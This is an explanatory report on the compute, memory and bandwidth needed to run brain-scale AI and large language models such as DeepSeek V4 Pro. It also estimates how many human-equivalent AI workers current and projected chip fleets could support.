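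The computer engineer denied that sharing weights saves working memory. He argued that a chip has to process all parts of an image in parallel to keep up with live video, and that each parallel unit needs its own copy of the weights. The small, fast stores next to the arithmetic circuits do keep temporary copies, but main memory needs only one copy of a convolutional network's weights, however large the image. Sharing also relieves the bottleneck, because the chip fetches a weight once and uses it at thousands of positions. The engineer later agreed that an AI probably would not need the full 68 TB and suggested loading only the specialised networks the current task requires, but he still doubted that it would fit on a 4090.

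Byrnes's estimate also depends on this kind of reuse. An RTX 4090 can read 10 GB 100 times a second, so to do 1e14 operations in that second, it must do 100 operations on each byte it reads. If each fact takes part in 1,000 calculations, there are enough operations per byte, provided the calculations happen close together. If they are spread over a minute, the card has to fetch the fact from memory again each time.

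Byrnes thinks the card may not need to read everything in its memory so often. Someone might need a hint before a painting reminds them of a drawing from school. If their brain compared the painting with every memory several times a second, they wouldn't need the hint. He concludes that most memories stay inactive until another thought points to them, which would leave bandwidth to spare.

The program also needs memory for short-term information, such as how recently each neuron fired. Byrnes considers this amount small because the cortex has only about 20 billion neurons, but one byte per neuron would take 20 GB, twice his figure for everything a person knows. The total of 30 GB would not fit on a card with 24 GB. To stay within that limit, the program has to represent each group of neurons as a single unit, as Byrnes expects it to. With one unit per minicolumn of 100 neurons, one byte per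 unit would take only 0.2 GB.

### Compact memory may cost computation

Cannell read a draft of the post and raised an objection that does not depend on how much the brain knows. As Byrnes understood him, squeezing human memory into a small space would greatly increase the computation needed to use it. A reply under the published post gives the example of storing a three-dimensional scene. A neural network can store the scene very compactly, but it has to run through all its parameters to work out what is at a single point. A tree or lookup table takes far more space but finds the point in a few steps. On this view, no system can save both space and computation at once, and the brain is a large lookup structure that uses little of itself at a time, while a language model is a compact one that uses all its parameters for every token.

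Byrnes tested this objection against GPT-3. If the brain uses extra synapses to reduce computation, it should think with far fewer operations than the more compact GPT-3. He estimated that one forward and backward pass through GPT-3 takes 3e11 FLOP. A tenth of the cortex, running at 1e13 FLOP/s for the 0.3 seconds that a thought might take, uses 3e12 FLOP. By this estimate, GPT-3 uses a tenth as many operations, the opposite of what the objection predicts.

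The reader who argued for lookup structures replied with different inputs. If the whole brain runs at 1e13 FLOP/s, the language areas use 3e11 FLOP per thought and GPT-3 needs about 8e11, so the two are roughly equal. The reader added that the brain learns language from perhaps a hundredth of the data, and that a larger network can learn from less. Running GPT-3 requires only the forward pass, which takes 3.5e11 FLOP at 2 FLOP per parameter, close to Byrnes's number. The estimate for the brain is much less certain, because even by Byrnes's count its speed could be anywhere between 1e13 and 1e14 FLOP/s, and nobody knows whether one token is equivalent to one thought. Still, the comparison makes it hard to argue that the brain's extra synapses save it several orders of magnitude of computation on language. It provides little evidence about other abilities, which GPT-3 lacked.

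Cannell also found it implausible that GPT-3 knows 100 times as much as a person, since people are more capable. Byrnes replied that people are better mainly at figuring out things they don't yet know how to do, which he attributes to how the brain learns, not how much it stores. But he couldn't rule out that Cannell was right, and he lowered his probabilities a little after reading the feedback.

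### The corrections of June 2024

A commenter reminded Byrnes of people with extraordinary memories. Kim Peek had reportedly memorised 9,000 or perhaps 12,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimated the text alone would take about 3 GB if a program stored references to whole words, and possibly much more. Peek could also recall phone books, which compress badly. Byrnes called his limit of 10 GB "pretty shaky" and said he was more comfortable with 100 GB.

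He wrote that this changed little because he had left himself plenty of room, but the card doesn't have enough memory. An RTX 4090 has 24 GB, so holding 100 GB takes five of them. A gaming PC could keep the rest in its main memory if the owner installed enough, but the link from there to the card carries only about 3e10 bytes per second, so reading all 100 GB would take over three seconds. A single card would still be enough if most memories stay dormant, or if typical people store much less than the limit. The second seems likely, since Peek was very unusual and inventing new technology doesn't obviously require a memory like his.

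In his other correction, Byrnes separates the information a system stores from its capacity to store it. A language model with 100 billion parameters trained on a single token has an enormous capacity but has learned almost nothing. He came to think that spare capacity helps with learning because a network can use it to keep track of a vast number of unlikely hypotheses, in case enough evidence slowly builds up to make one worth believing. This would also explain why training a big model and then compressing it works better than training a small one from the start.

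An AI that has finished learning could discard the hypotheses, but Byrnes expects human-level AI to keep learning while it works, so it would have to keep some of them. He guesses that they matter for less than 1% of spikes through synapses and that the AI can do everything else with a compact store of what it believes. Even 1% of 1e14 spikes per second, at one byte each, would use all the memory bandwidth of an RTX 4090. If the hypotheses took 100 TB, they would have to be stored on disks, and a fast solid-state disk reads about 7e9 bytes per second. The share of spikes that need them would then have to be below 0.01%, unless the hypotheses also compress well. Byrnes listed needing 10 to 100 TB of memory among the ways he might be wrong, and his correction makes it clearer how that could happen.

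### Bits per parameter

Measurements of how much language models memorise offer a partial check on the step from GPT-3 to the brain. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin, Guo and colleagues trained small GPT-style models, with roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on random strings. Random strings contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. As the researchers added data, the amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit parameters raised this limit only slightly.

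If that holds for GPT-3, which is thousands of times larger than any of these models, its 175 billion parameters can store about 79 GB. This is close to Byrnes's guess of 100 GB after compression, which supports the part of his argument about GPT-3. The estimate doesn't show how much of that capacity GPT-3 had filled with useful knowledge, or how much a person knows by comparison.

The measurement also shows that storing 10 GB of information can take more than 10 GB of memory. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a network needs 22 billion parameters to store 10 GB. Those parameters occupy 22 GB at 8 bits each, which just fits on an RTX 4090, but 44 GB at 16 bits, which is too much for the card. Storing 100 GB of information would take 220 GB at 8 bits per parameter, or ten cards. To keep a comfortable margin, Byrnes would need a way to store knowledge more densely than an ordinary neural network does.

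### Chips with memory beside the arithmetic

Cannell expects AI to eventually move to neuromorphic chips, which copy the brain by storing weights in or next to the circuits that use them. Intel's Hala Point, a research machine from 2024, connects 1,152 such chips. It supports up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses and draws at most 2,600 watts. Reaching 1e14 synapses would take about 780 of these machines and 2 megawatts, about 100,000 times the power a brain uses.

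Cerebras, a chip company, uses ordinary arithmetic but puts 44 GB of memory on a single chip the size of a dinner plate. The 2024 version fetches 2.1e16 bytes per second and has an advertised peak of 1.25e17 FLOP/s, or about six operations per byte. Byrnes's 10 GB would fit on one of these chips, which has 20,000 times the memory bandwidth of an RTX 4090, while 100 TB of synapses would take 2,300 chips. Such chips therefore help much more if the brain's knowledge can be compressed than if every connection has to be stored.

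Ordinary GPUs waste less of their computing capacity when they run many minds at once. Cannell estimates that about 1,000 GPUs can hold one brain-sized network and have enough spare arithmetic to run about 1,000 copies of it, because each weight they fetch can serve every copy. On that estimate, running one copy takes nearly as much hardware as running a thousand. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* suggests that whether engineers can cheaply remove this imbalance between memory and arithmetic may affect how far a few actors dominate the market for running AI.

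## What it takes to run a large language model

Anyone can calculate how much a language model with published weights computes and stores, whereas hardware estimates for the brain rest on guesses about both. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released V4 Pro in April 2026 and described its design in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token.

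### Two operations per parameter

The rule of about 2 FLOP per active parameter comes from multiplying lists of numbers by matrices of parameters. A matrix that turns n numbers into m numbers has m × n parameters. Each output is a sum of n products, which takes n multiplications and n − 1 additions, so all m outputs take about 2 × m × n FLOP, or 2 per parameter. One matrix in V4 Pro turns 7,168 numbers into 3,072, so it has 22 million parameters and takes 44 million FLOP. The matrices that each token passes through have 49 billion parameters in total, so a token takes 2 × 49 billion, or 9.8e10 FLOP.

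The rule leaves out most of the computation in attention, the step in which the model compares the current token with earlier ones and uses information from the relevant ones. These comparisons use no parameters, and their number grows with the length of the text. Based on V4 Pro's published dimensions, they add about 12% to the total after 8,000 tokens. After a million tokens, they take about 2e11 FLOP per token, twice as much as the calculations that use the parameters.

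### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

To run V4 Pro, a program splits the prompt into tokens and looks up a list of 7,168 numbers for each one. The lists pass through 61 layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then further matrices process each token separately. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to each of about 129,000 possible next tokens. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next.

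The whole prompt is available from the start, so the chips can process its tokens together and use each weight they fetch thousands of times. Arithmetic therefore usually limits how fast the model reads the prompt. When the model writes, each new token depends on the one before. If the chips are working on a single answer, they must fetch all the active weights again for every token, so memory bandwidth usually limits the speed.

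Morph's *InferenceX, explained* lists a run of V4 Pro with one user on B300s, NVIDIA data-centre chips from the generation before Rubin. The chips read a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and produced the first token of the answer within 0.35 seconds. They then wrote 216 tokens per second, so a 1,000-token answer would take almost five seconds, although it needs only an eighth as much arithmetic as reading the prompt. vLLM (2026), a software project for running language models, measured an older DeepSeek model on similar chips. Each chip processed 22,476 tokens per second when it only read, but 3,072 when it wrote 1,000 tokens for every 2,000 it read.

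Large services often process prompts and generate answers on separate groups of chips, so that a burst of new prompts doesn't interrupt answers in progress. They then have to send data from the first group to the second.

### Serving many users at once

Once a chip has fetched a weight to generate one user's next token, it can also use that weight for other users' tokens, which takes little extra time. Engineers call this batching, and it greatly lowers the price of each token.

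In May 2026 the chip research firm SemiAnalysis tested V4 Pro for its public benchmark, InferenceX. It used a rack of GB200s, which are also from the generation before Rubin, with prompts of 8,192 tokens and answers of 1,024. The firm's *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* gives the results, counting both tokens read and tokens written. With one user, each chip handled 32.8 tokens per second, and a million tokens cost $18.72. With 4,096 simultaneous requests, each chip handled 8,933 tokens per second, and a million tokens cost $0.07.

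This slows each user's answer. In the same test, the speed per user fell from 74 tokens per second to 15. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* reports later runs on B200 chips that show the trade-off at higher speeds. Each chip handled 2,742 tokens per second when each user received 75 tokens per second, but 208 when each received 200.

### The key-value cache

Attention needs information about every earlier token. Recomputing it at each step would be very wasteful, so the program saves two lists of numbers per token in each layer, a key and a value. The key helps the model decide whether an earlier token is relevant, and the value holds what it takes from that token. In the standard design, this key-value cache takes up

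bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens × conversations

where the 2 stands for the key and the value, and the heads are parts of the attention step that work side by side. A model with 61 layers, 8 heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number needs about 250 KB for each token. A conversation of 9,216 tokens then takes 2.3 GB, and one of a million tokens takes 250 GB. Unlike the weights, the cache belongs to one conversation, so every additional user adds to the memory in use.

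DeepSeek cut this to about 2% for very long texts. V4 Pro uses one list of numbers as both key and value, stores most of them in 8 bits each, and merges the entries of every 4 tokens in about half the layers and of every 128 tokens in the rest. By these dimensions, the 9,216-token conversation takes about 50 MB. Eight GB200s have 736 GB left after loading the model, enough for 320 such conversations with the standard cache and more than 14,000 with V4 Pro's.

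The model could miss details because it sees older text mostly through summaries, and in half of the layers it selects only 1,024 of them for each token. In DeepSeek's own tests, the smaller V4 Flash scored 44.7 on LongBench-V2, a benchmark with long documents, while the larger but older V3.2 scored 40.2. The compression evidently didn't ruin long-text performance, but the two models also differ in training, so we can't tell from the scores how much performance was lost.

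A saved cache can also keep the chips from having to process the same text twice. DeepSeek keeps caches on disk for requests that begin with the same text, such as successive steps of a coding agent. Counting cached tokens can make speeds look much higher. SemiAnalysis counted 42,233 tokens per second for each B200 in a coding benchmark, but most of each request came from a saved cache, so few of those tokens needed a full pass through the model.

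### Mixture-of-experts models

V4 Pro leaves most of its parameters idle for each token because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has 384 small networks called experts, and a router picks 6 of them for each token. One more expert processes every token. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. If V4 Pro were dense, each token would take 3.2e12 FLOP, 33 times as much as it does now.

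The dense Llama 3.1 405B takes about 8e11 FLOP per token, eight times as much as V4 Pro. StorageReview reports that Llama reached 271 tokens per second per chip in an industry benchmark on NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra chips. In SemiAnalysis's run with 4,096 requests, V4 Pro generated about 990 tokens per second per chip. The tests and chips differ, so these speeds are only roughly comparable.

The idle experts still have to be in memory because any token may need them, and they store useful information. Before the final stages of training, V4 Pro answered 55% of the questions on a factual knowledge test, while V4 Flash, with 284 billion parameters, answered 30%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, Pro scored 87.5 and Flash 86.9. Flash also uses fewer parameters per token, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of total size, but it fits the idea that knowledge requires memory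 more than it requires arithmetic.

Batching works less well with experts. If 64 users each need a token and the router's choices are independent, their tokens use about 244 of the 384 experts in each layer. The chips read 41 times as many experts as they would for one user, to produce 64 times as many tokens. Savings become large only when a batch has hundreds of users and each expert serves several of them at once. For batches that large, a service usually spreads the experts over several chips, which exchange data before and after every layer of experts. SemiAnalysis counts hundreds of these exchanges per token. Links within a rack carry 900 GB per second for each chip, compared with 50 GB per second between racks, so operators try to keep a model's experts in one rack.

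### Fewer bits per parameter

DeepSeek stores the experts' parameters in 4 bits each and most of the others in 8. Each of the 61 layers has 384 experts, and each expert consists of three matrices with 22 million parameters each. Together, the experts have 1.55 trillion parameters and take up 774 GB. The other 25 billion parameters take up about 25 GB. The total is about 800 GB, compared with 3.2 TB if every parameter had 16 bits.

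The chips also have to read less data for each token. They read 12 GB of experts and 25 GB of everything else, or 37 GB in total, compared with 98 GB at 16 bits.

A 4-bit number can take at most 16 values, so rounding discards a lot of detail. To limit the loss, each block of 32 parameters shares a scale factor, and DeepSeek trained the model further with the rounding in place so that it could adapt. Using 4-bit parameters saves memory and bandwidth, but it doesn't speed up the arithmetic on existing chips, because multiplying a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one takes as long as multiplying two 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek estimates that future chips could do this mixed multiplication a third more efficiently.

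### Drafting with a smaller model

A single user can't benefit from batching, but speculative decoding can process several of that user's tokens at once. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the predictions in one pass, much as it processes a prompt.

*DSpark* (2026), which describes DeepSeek's version, gives the standard rule for accepting a guess. If the small model gave a token probability p and the large model gives it probability q, the program accepts it with probability q/p, or always if q is larger than p. For example, if the small model gave a token 50% and the large model gives it 25%, the program accepts it half the time. When the program rejects a guess, it takes a replacement from the large model and discards all later guesses. This rule gives answers the same probabilities as they would have without drafting, so their quality doesn't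 suffer.

Later guesses fail more often. In *TreeSpark* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters accepted DSpark's first guess 79% of the time and its seventh 25% of the time. Even so, *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) found that DSpark made a model with 285 billion parameters write 2.7 to 3.8 times as fast on mathematics and coding tests, while a simpler drafter made it 1.8 to 1.9 times as fast. V4 Pro's original built-in drafter did worse when the cloud company Lambda tested it on one server. The model accepted about a third of the guesses when the drafter made two at a time, which gives about 1.7 tokens per pass.

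*When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* (2026) states that a better drafter is worthwhile only if it increases the number of accepted tokens by a larger proportion than the work per step. This is harder to achieve with a mixture-of-experts model. Checking five guesses along with the current token would use about 35 experts per layer instead of 6 if each token's experts were chosen independently. The chips would have to read 95 GB instead of 37, so drafting would save bandwidth only if each pass produced more than about 2.5 tokens. Neighbouring tokens may share experts more often than that, which would reduce the amount of data read. In a large batch, rejected guesses also use computing capacity that could have served other users. DeepSeek's newer V4.1 Flash therefore adjusts the number of guesses it checks to the load on the system, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

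### V4 Pro on eight chips

Eight GB200s together can read 6.4e13 bytes and perform 4e16 8-bit operations per second. The table compares the resulting theoretical speed limits for one user and for 2,000 users receiving answers at the same time, each with 50 MB of cache.

| | One user | 2,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| Data to read per step | 37 GB | 900 GB |
| Time to read it | 0.58 ms | 14 ms |
| Arithmetic per step | 9.8e10 FLOP | 2.0e14 FLOP |
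| Time for the arithmetic | 0.0025 ms | 4.9 ms |
| Limit, tokens per second for each user | 1,700 | 71 |
| Limit, tokens per second in total | 1,700 | 142,000 |
| Measured, tokens per second for each user | 74 | 15 |
| Measured, tokens per second in total | 74 | 32,000 |

The measured speeds come from SemiAnalysis's tests in May, which used no drafting. The right-hand column comes from its test with 4,096 open requests, in which eight chips generated answers and another 24 processed prompts. The throughput implies that about 2,100 requests were receiving tokens at any moment, while the others were waiting for their prompts to be processed. The average wait was about a minute. Few customers would accept that, so a responsive chat service would cost more than $0.07 per million tokens.

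The chips reached 22% of the theoretical limit with many users but 4% with one. Each of the single user's tokens took 13 milliseconds, or about 0.2 milliseconds per layer, although reading a layer's weights should take 0.01 milliseconds. Most of the remaining time was probably spent starting kernels and passing partial results between chips, which take about as long for one token as for many.

Drafting and better software have since narrowed the gap. NVIDIA claims more than 150 tokens per second per user for V4 Pro on GB200s, and the B300 run reached 216. Measured speeds can change quickly after a model's release. SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* reports that 26 days of software work raised throughput on AMD's MI355X from 20 to 2,256 tokens per second per chip. New hardware raises the limits themselves, and eight Rubin GPUs would multiply those in the table by about 2.4.

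### Ten tokens per second and the brain

Epoch AI put the speed of human thought at about 380 words per minute, or 8.4 tokens per second. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, assumed 10 words, or 13 tokens, per second. At 10 tokens per second, V4 Pro needs 9.8e11 FLOP/s, about a thousandth of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain.

If V4 Pro can do a task in about as many tokens as a person would use to think it through, 1e12 FLOP/s is enough to keep up with the person. So the brain estimate can be far too high for particular tasks, including some that people find hard. This is consistent with Carlsmith, who claims only that 1e15 FLOP/s is probably sufficient.

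But a token doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of human thought. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would suggest, and other tasks may take many more. If a model needs ten times as many tokens as the person, it has to write 100 per second to keep up, which takes 1e13 FLOP/s. If it needs a thousand times as many, it has to write 10,000 per second, which takes 1e15 FLOP/s, and the gap disappears. Eight GB200s could write only 1,700 tokens per second for one user without drafting, so the model would fall behind unless it could divide the task into parts and work on them in parallel.

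The gap is also no evidence about tasks that the model fails at no matter how long it writes. The brain estimate includes vision, movement and learning, which continue while a person thinks about a sentence, whereas V4 Pro's parameters stay fixed while it runs. If only a tenth of the brain were working on the sentence, the fair comparison would be with 1e14 FLOP/s, and the gap would be a factor of a hundred.

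At 10 tokens per second, V4 Pro needs a hundredth of the 1e14 FLOP/s Byrnes allows for, but 800 GB of memory instead of his 10 or 100 GB. An RTX 4090 has over 600 times the necessary 8-bit speed and more than twice the necessary memory bandwidth, but it would take 34 of them to hold the weights.

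## How many human-equivalent workers a given amount of hardware supports

In SemiAnalysis's test with 4,096 requests, eight chips running V4 Pro wrote about 32,000 tokens per second. If a person thinks at 10 tokens per second, that is as fast as 3,200 people think. Whether the chips could do the work of 3,200 people depends on how many tokens the model needs for each hour of human work. In general,

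human-equivalent workers = compute available ÷ compute per worker

A human-equivalent worker is the amount of AI output that matches one person working at normal speed, counting only tasks the AI can do. Analysts know roughly how many chips the big AI companies use, so published counts of workers differ mainly because they assume different amounts of compute per worker. Some people base that amount on an estimate of the human brain's computation, while others multiply the number of tokens a worker needs by the FLOP per token.

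### Running a model on the chips that trained it

In 2023 Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how many copies of GPT-4 OpenAI could run on the chips that had trained it. He put the training compute at 3e25 FLOP over 115 days, or about 3e18 FLOP/s.

Davidson inferred GPT-4's size from two rules of thumb. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of data, and it uses compute most efficiently with about 20 tokens per parameter. Training a model with N parameters therefore takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP. Setting this equal to 3e25 FLOP gives N = 5e11, or 500 billion parameters. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter, or 1e12 FLOP in total, so the chips could generate 3 million tokens per second. He allowed each copy 10 tokens per second, a deliberately generous figure for everything one person writes, says and thinks, so the chips could run 300,000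 copies.

The calculation assumes that running the model uses the chips as fully as training it did. Dean assumes 30% to 40% utilization for training but about 10% for serving customers. With those figures, Davidson's count would fall to roughly 100,000.

Davidson then assumed that GPT-5 would have ten times as many parameters as GPT-4 and train on ten times as much data. Training it would take 100 times as much compute, but generating a token would take only ten times as much, so the chips that trained GPT-5 could run 3 million copies of it. With another increase of the same size, the chips that trained GPT-6 could run 30 million copies of it.

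Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expected the cost per token to stay flat. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he pointed out that GPT-4 cost less to use than GPT-3 had at its release. He also gave a theoretical reason. Suppose chips and better algorithms each contribute a factor of 100 to a model's training. The best model size grows with the square root of the combined factor of 10,000, so the new model is 100 times as large. If the better algorithms also make running a model 100 times cheaper, the cost per token stays the same. He assumed 100 tokens per minute for each worker, a sixth of Davidson's rate, and predicted perhaps 100 million human-equivalents, soon running at more than ten times human speed.

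Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that the chips used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, given the cluster sizes he expected by about 2027. Each copy would work at 10 to 100 times human speed, so together they would equal tens or hundreds of millions of human workers. He based the speed on how fast models read and write a page. But a model that writes a page in 20 seconds may have to write many more pages than a person to finish the same task.

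So far, Aschenbrenner's assumption about the computing needed per token has held up better than Davidson's. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 uses 50 to 300 billion parameters per token, fewer than the 500 billion Davidson inferred for GPT-4.

### The same method carried forward to 2030

If the largest training run of 2030 uses 1.9e29 FLOP over 100 days, its chips perform 2.2e22 FLOP/s. If each human-equivalent worker needs 10 words, or 13.3 tokens, per second, the number of workers these chips can support depends on how much compute the model is assumed to use per token.

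| Assumption | Calculation | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per token grows as fast as training compute | Training takes 9e11 times as much compute as one token, as with GPT-3 | 7,800 |
| A worker needs as much compute as a brain | 2.2e22 ÷ 1e15 FLOP/s | 22 million |
| The model has 100 times GPT-4's parameters | 102 million H100-equivalents × 2.56 tokens per second each | 20 million |
| Cost per token stays flat | OpenAI's estimated 9 million tokens per second in 2024, multiplied by the growth in training compute | 6.1 billion |

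The highest count is almost 800,000 times the lowest. There is little reason to believe the lowest, because it assumes that a model trained with a million times more compute also needs a million times more compute per token. The highest assumes that a model capable of any professional's work needs no more compute per token than GPT-4. The count in the third row would rise to 65 million if chips reached 50% of their theoretical speed instead of 15%.

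A fifth method adjusts these counts for how much a model gets done with each token. If a model needs 1,000 times as many tokens as a person to do the same work, the count of 6.1 billion workers falls to 6.1 million and the count of 20 million falls to 20,000.

### Many slow copies or a few fast ones

The same chips can run many copies of a model slowly or fewer copies quickly. Dean calculated this tradeoff for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. He used memory bandwidth instead of FLOP because bandwidth usually limits how fast models generate text.

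He imagines a 2027 chip with 17.8 TB of memory that reads 7.2e14 bytes per second, running a model with 10 trillion parameters stored in 4 bits each. The weights take up 5 TB, and the key-value caches of 440 conversations, each 20,000 tokens long, take up another 11 TB. The chip reads all 16 TB at every step to add one token to each conversation, so each conversation gets 45 tokens per second. At one copy per conversation, 1,000 chips run 440,000 copies. An operator could instead split the weights across each group of ten chips and serve only ten conversations per group. The 1,000 chips would then run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each, which is 30 times as fast, but they would produce only a fifteenth as many tokens in total.

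The larger number, 440,000 copies, looks too high. With a standard cache at 4 bits per number, the model's dimensions imply 250 GB per conversation, so only 44 would fit in memory. A compressed cache like V4 Pro's would solve that problem, but the chips still couldn't do enough computation. Writing 45 tokens per second for each of 440,000 copies takes 4e20 FLOP/s, twice what the 1,000 chips can do at 8-bit precision.

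Dean forecasts 300,000 copies running at 230 tokens per second in early 2027, and 600,000 at 430 tokens per second by the end of that year, after the model has shrunk to 2 trillion parameters. If one person works at 13.3 tokens per second, these equal about 5 million and 19 million workers. His summary gives a higher year-end figure of about a million copies at 50 times human speed, or 50 million workers. All of the copies would run on 6% of one company's computing power.

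### Tokens per working day

Epoch AI based its estimate of 7 million digital workers for OpenAI on how many tokens GPT-5 processed each day, which it estimated in two ways. The first started from the roughly 480,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI used for running models. These could perform about 1e25 FLOP per day, enough for 17 to 100 trillion tokens at 1e11 to 6e11 FLOP per token. The second started from usage. ChatGPT probably sent about 4 billion messages a day, averaging 4,000 tokens, and other companies' software added perhaps a quarter to that, for a total of 20 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's combined median was 19 trillion. For comparison, Google reported about 35 trillion a day for its own models.

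Epoch AI then estimated the number of tokens in a human workday. A person who thinks at 380 words per minute for eight hours would produce about 240,000 tokens. But GPT-5 may need more or fewer tokens to do the same work, so Epoch AI also used results from METR, a research group that tests AI agents (models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks). GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which scales to 0.8 to 8 million for an eight-hour day.

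| Basis | Tokens per workday | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 240,000 | 80 million |
| METR's tasks, low end | 800,000 | 24 million |
| METR's tasks, high end | 8 million | 2.4 million |
| Epoch AI's combined median | 2.7 million (implied) | 7 million |

The 90% interval, from 400,000 to around 300 million workers, is wider than the range in the table because the number of tokens per day is also uncertain. Software tasks are a narrow sample of human work.

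Epoch AI describes the difference between its 7 million workers and the 100,000 from the brain estimate as 500-fold, but it is only 70-fold. The 500 may be left over from an earlier version with a higher estimate, since the article's abstract, as given in Epoch AI's bibliographic entry, refers to "tens of millions" of workers.

Even a factor of 70 overstates the difference, because the 7 million workers each work eight hours a day while the 100,000 brains run 24 hours a day. Counted in eight-hour workdays, the brain estimate gives about 350,000 workers, a twentyfold difference. Epoch AI's median therefore implies about 5e13 FLOP/s per worker during working hours.

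Milkweed's *Compute as People* gives a similar figure, estimating that half an hour on an H100 can replace an hour of expert labour on tasks that models already solve. Half an H100 has a peak of 1e15 8-bit operations per second, but at 5% to 30% utilization it does only 5e13 to 3e14 useful ones. By this estimate, the 4 million H100-equivalents that NVIDIA had sold by the end of 2024 could do the work of 8 million people at once. Milkweed compares this with roughly 1 billion knowledge workers worldwide.

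### Newer estimates and larger fleets

OpenAI now has many more chips than Epoch AI used in its calculation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI at the end of 2025 and reports that the company split its computing about evenly that year between research and running models for customers. Half of that total is 870,000, or 1.8 times the 480,000 in the earlier estimate, so the 7 million workers would rise to about 13 million if nothing else changed.

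01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) gives a lower count of 6.8 million AI workers for the whole world in March 2026. Each worker generates 57.6 million tokens a month, or 100 per second during a 40-hour week. One of the paper's three methods divides AI providers' annual revenue of about $90 billion by the cost of such a worker. This measures how much AI work customers pay for, which can be far less than the hardware could do.

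In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Epoch AI later estimated how much all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could do if they ran Kimi K2.6. These chips make up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Kimi K2.6, an openly available Chinese model, scores about as high as GPT-5 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, so it makes some sense to apply the figure of 2.7 million tokens per workday to it.

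| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Tokens written per second | Workers at 2.7 million tokens per workday |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 640 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 190 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 16 million |

Coding agents read about 25,000 tokens per request on average, so the middle row is the most relevant to them. Long coding sessions can use far more tokens than the last row covers. The amount of text an agent has to keep in context can change the count fortyfold, and calculations that use only FLOP per parameter leave this out.

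Which chips to count depends partly on economics. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI's share was 10% to 15%. A company whose AI could do any remote job could probably outbid other customers for the rest, because it could turn rented chips directly into revenue. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. At 5% to 30% utilization, these could run 2 to 12 million workers at 1e15 FLOP/s each, or 20 to 120 million at Byrnes's upper bound of 1e14 FLOP/s each.

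A company's computing power can grow faster than the world's supply of chips only for a while. If OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their own each year while the world's total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, their AI workforces can grow only if more chips are produced or each AI worker needs less compute.

### Why the first expert-level systems may be few

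AI systems use more tokens per task than they did when Davidson made his estimate, which on its own raises the compute per worker. Models now write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and agents use many more tokens on tool use, checking and corrections. GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on METR's one-hour tasks, 17 to 170 times the roughly 6,000 tokens that Aschenbrenner equated with an hour of his own work.

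Repeated attempts also increase the compute needed per task. If a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts and a program can recognise a correct solution, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success, but use 22 times the compute of a single attempt. When nothing can reliably check the answers, extra attempts help much less.

Developers can therefore reach a given level of ability earlier by spending more on each task. *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* argues that this may make the first AIs able to replace top experts expensive and scarce. Its rough calculation assumes that such AIs arrive in about three years and cost $3,000 per hour of expert work, ten times the $300 a human expert is paid. It starts from the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on computing in 2024, or $570,000 per hour. If spending triples every year, it reaches $15 million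 per hour after three years, enough to run 5,000 of these AIs at a time. Because AIs can work about four times as many hours per week as people, they would do the work of 20,000 human experts.

The spending assumption has held up well. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on computing in 2025 and has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, each more than triple the year before. The tenfold cost is only an assumption, and the number of workers is inversely proportional to it. If each AI worker cost the same as a human, the same budget would pay for 200,000 workers.

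One commenter asked how long the shortage would last and suggested that three months might make little difference. The post's author agreed that it could be that short. If costs fell fiftyfold in a year, 20,000 workers would become a million. But the author thought the shortage would matter, because by the time expert-level AI is cheap, the same money could buy fewer but far more capable systems. A company might also run cheaper models on more tasks instead of using expensive experts, if that gets more done.

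Another commenter said "human equivalents" was a fine simplification for many purposes, but warned that it can hide important differences, since an AI might be 10% better than people at deep conceptual work and ten times better at work that benefits from speed and parallel effort. The author replied that the count is at least a lower bound for an AI that beats experts at everything. It isn't a lower bound for an AI that can't do some of the work, such as today's.

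### What an hour of AI work costs

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Toby Ord of Oxford University's AI governance initiative asked whether the most capable agents were becoming more expensive relative to people. He used a METR chart that relates spending to time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes with a 50% success rate. He divided the cost of a task by the time a human needs for it to get an hourly rate, which can be compared with about $120 an hour for a software engineer.

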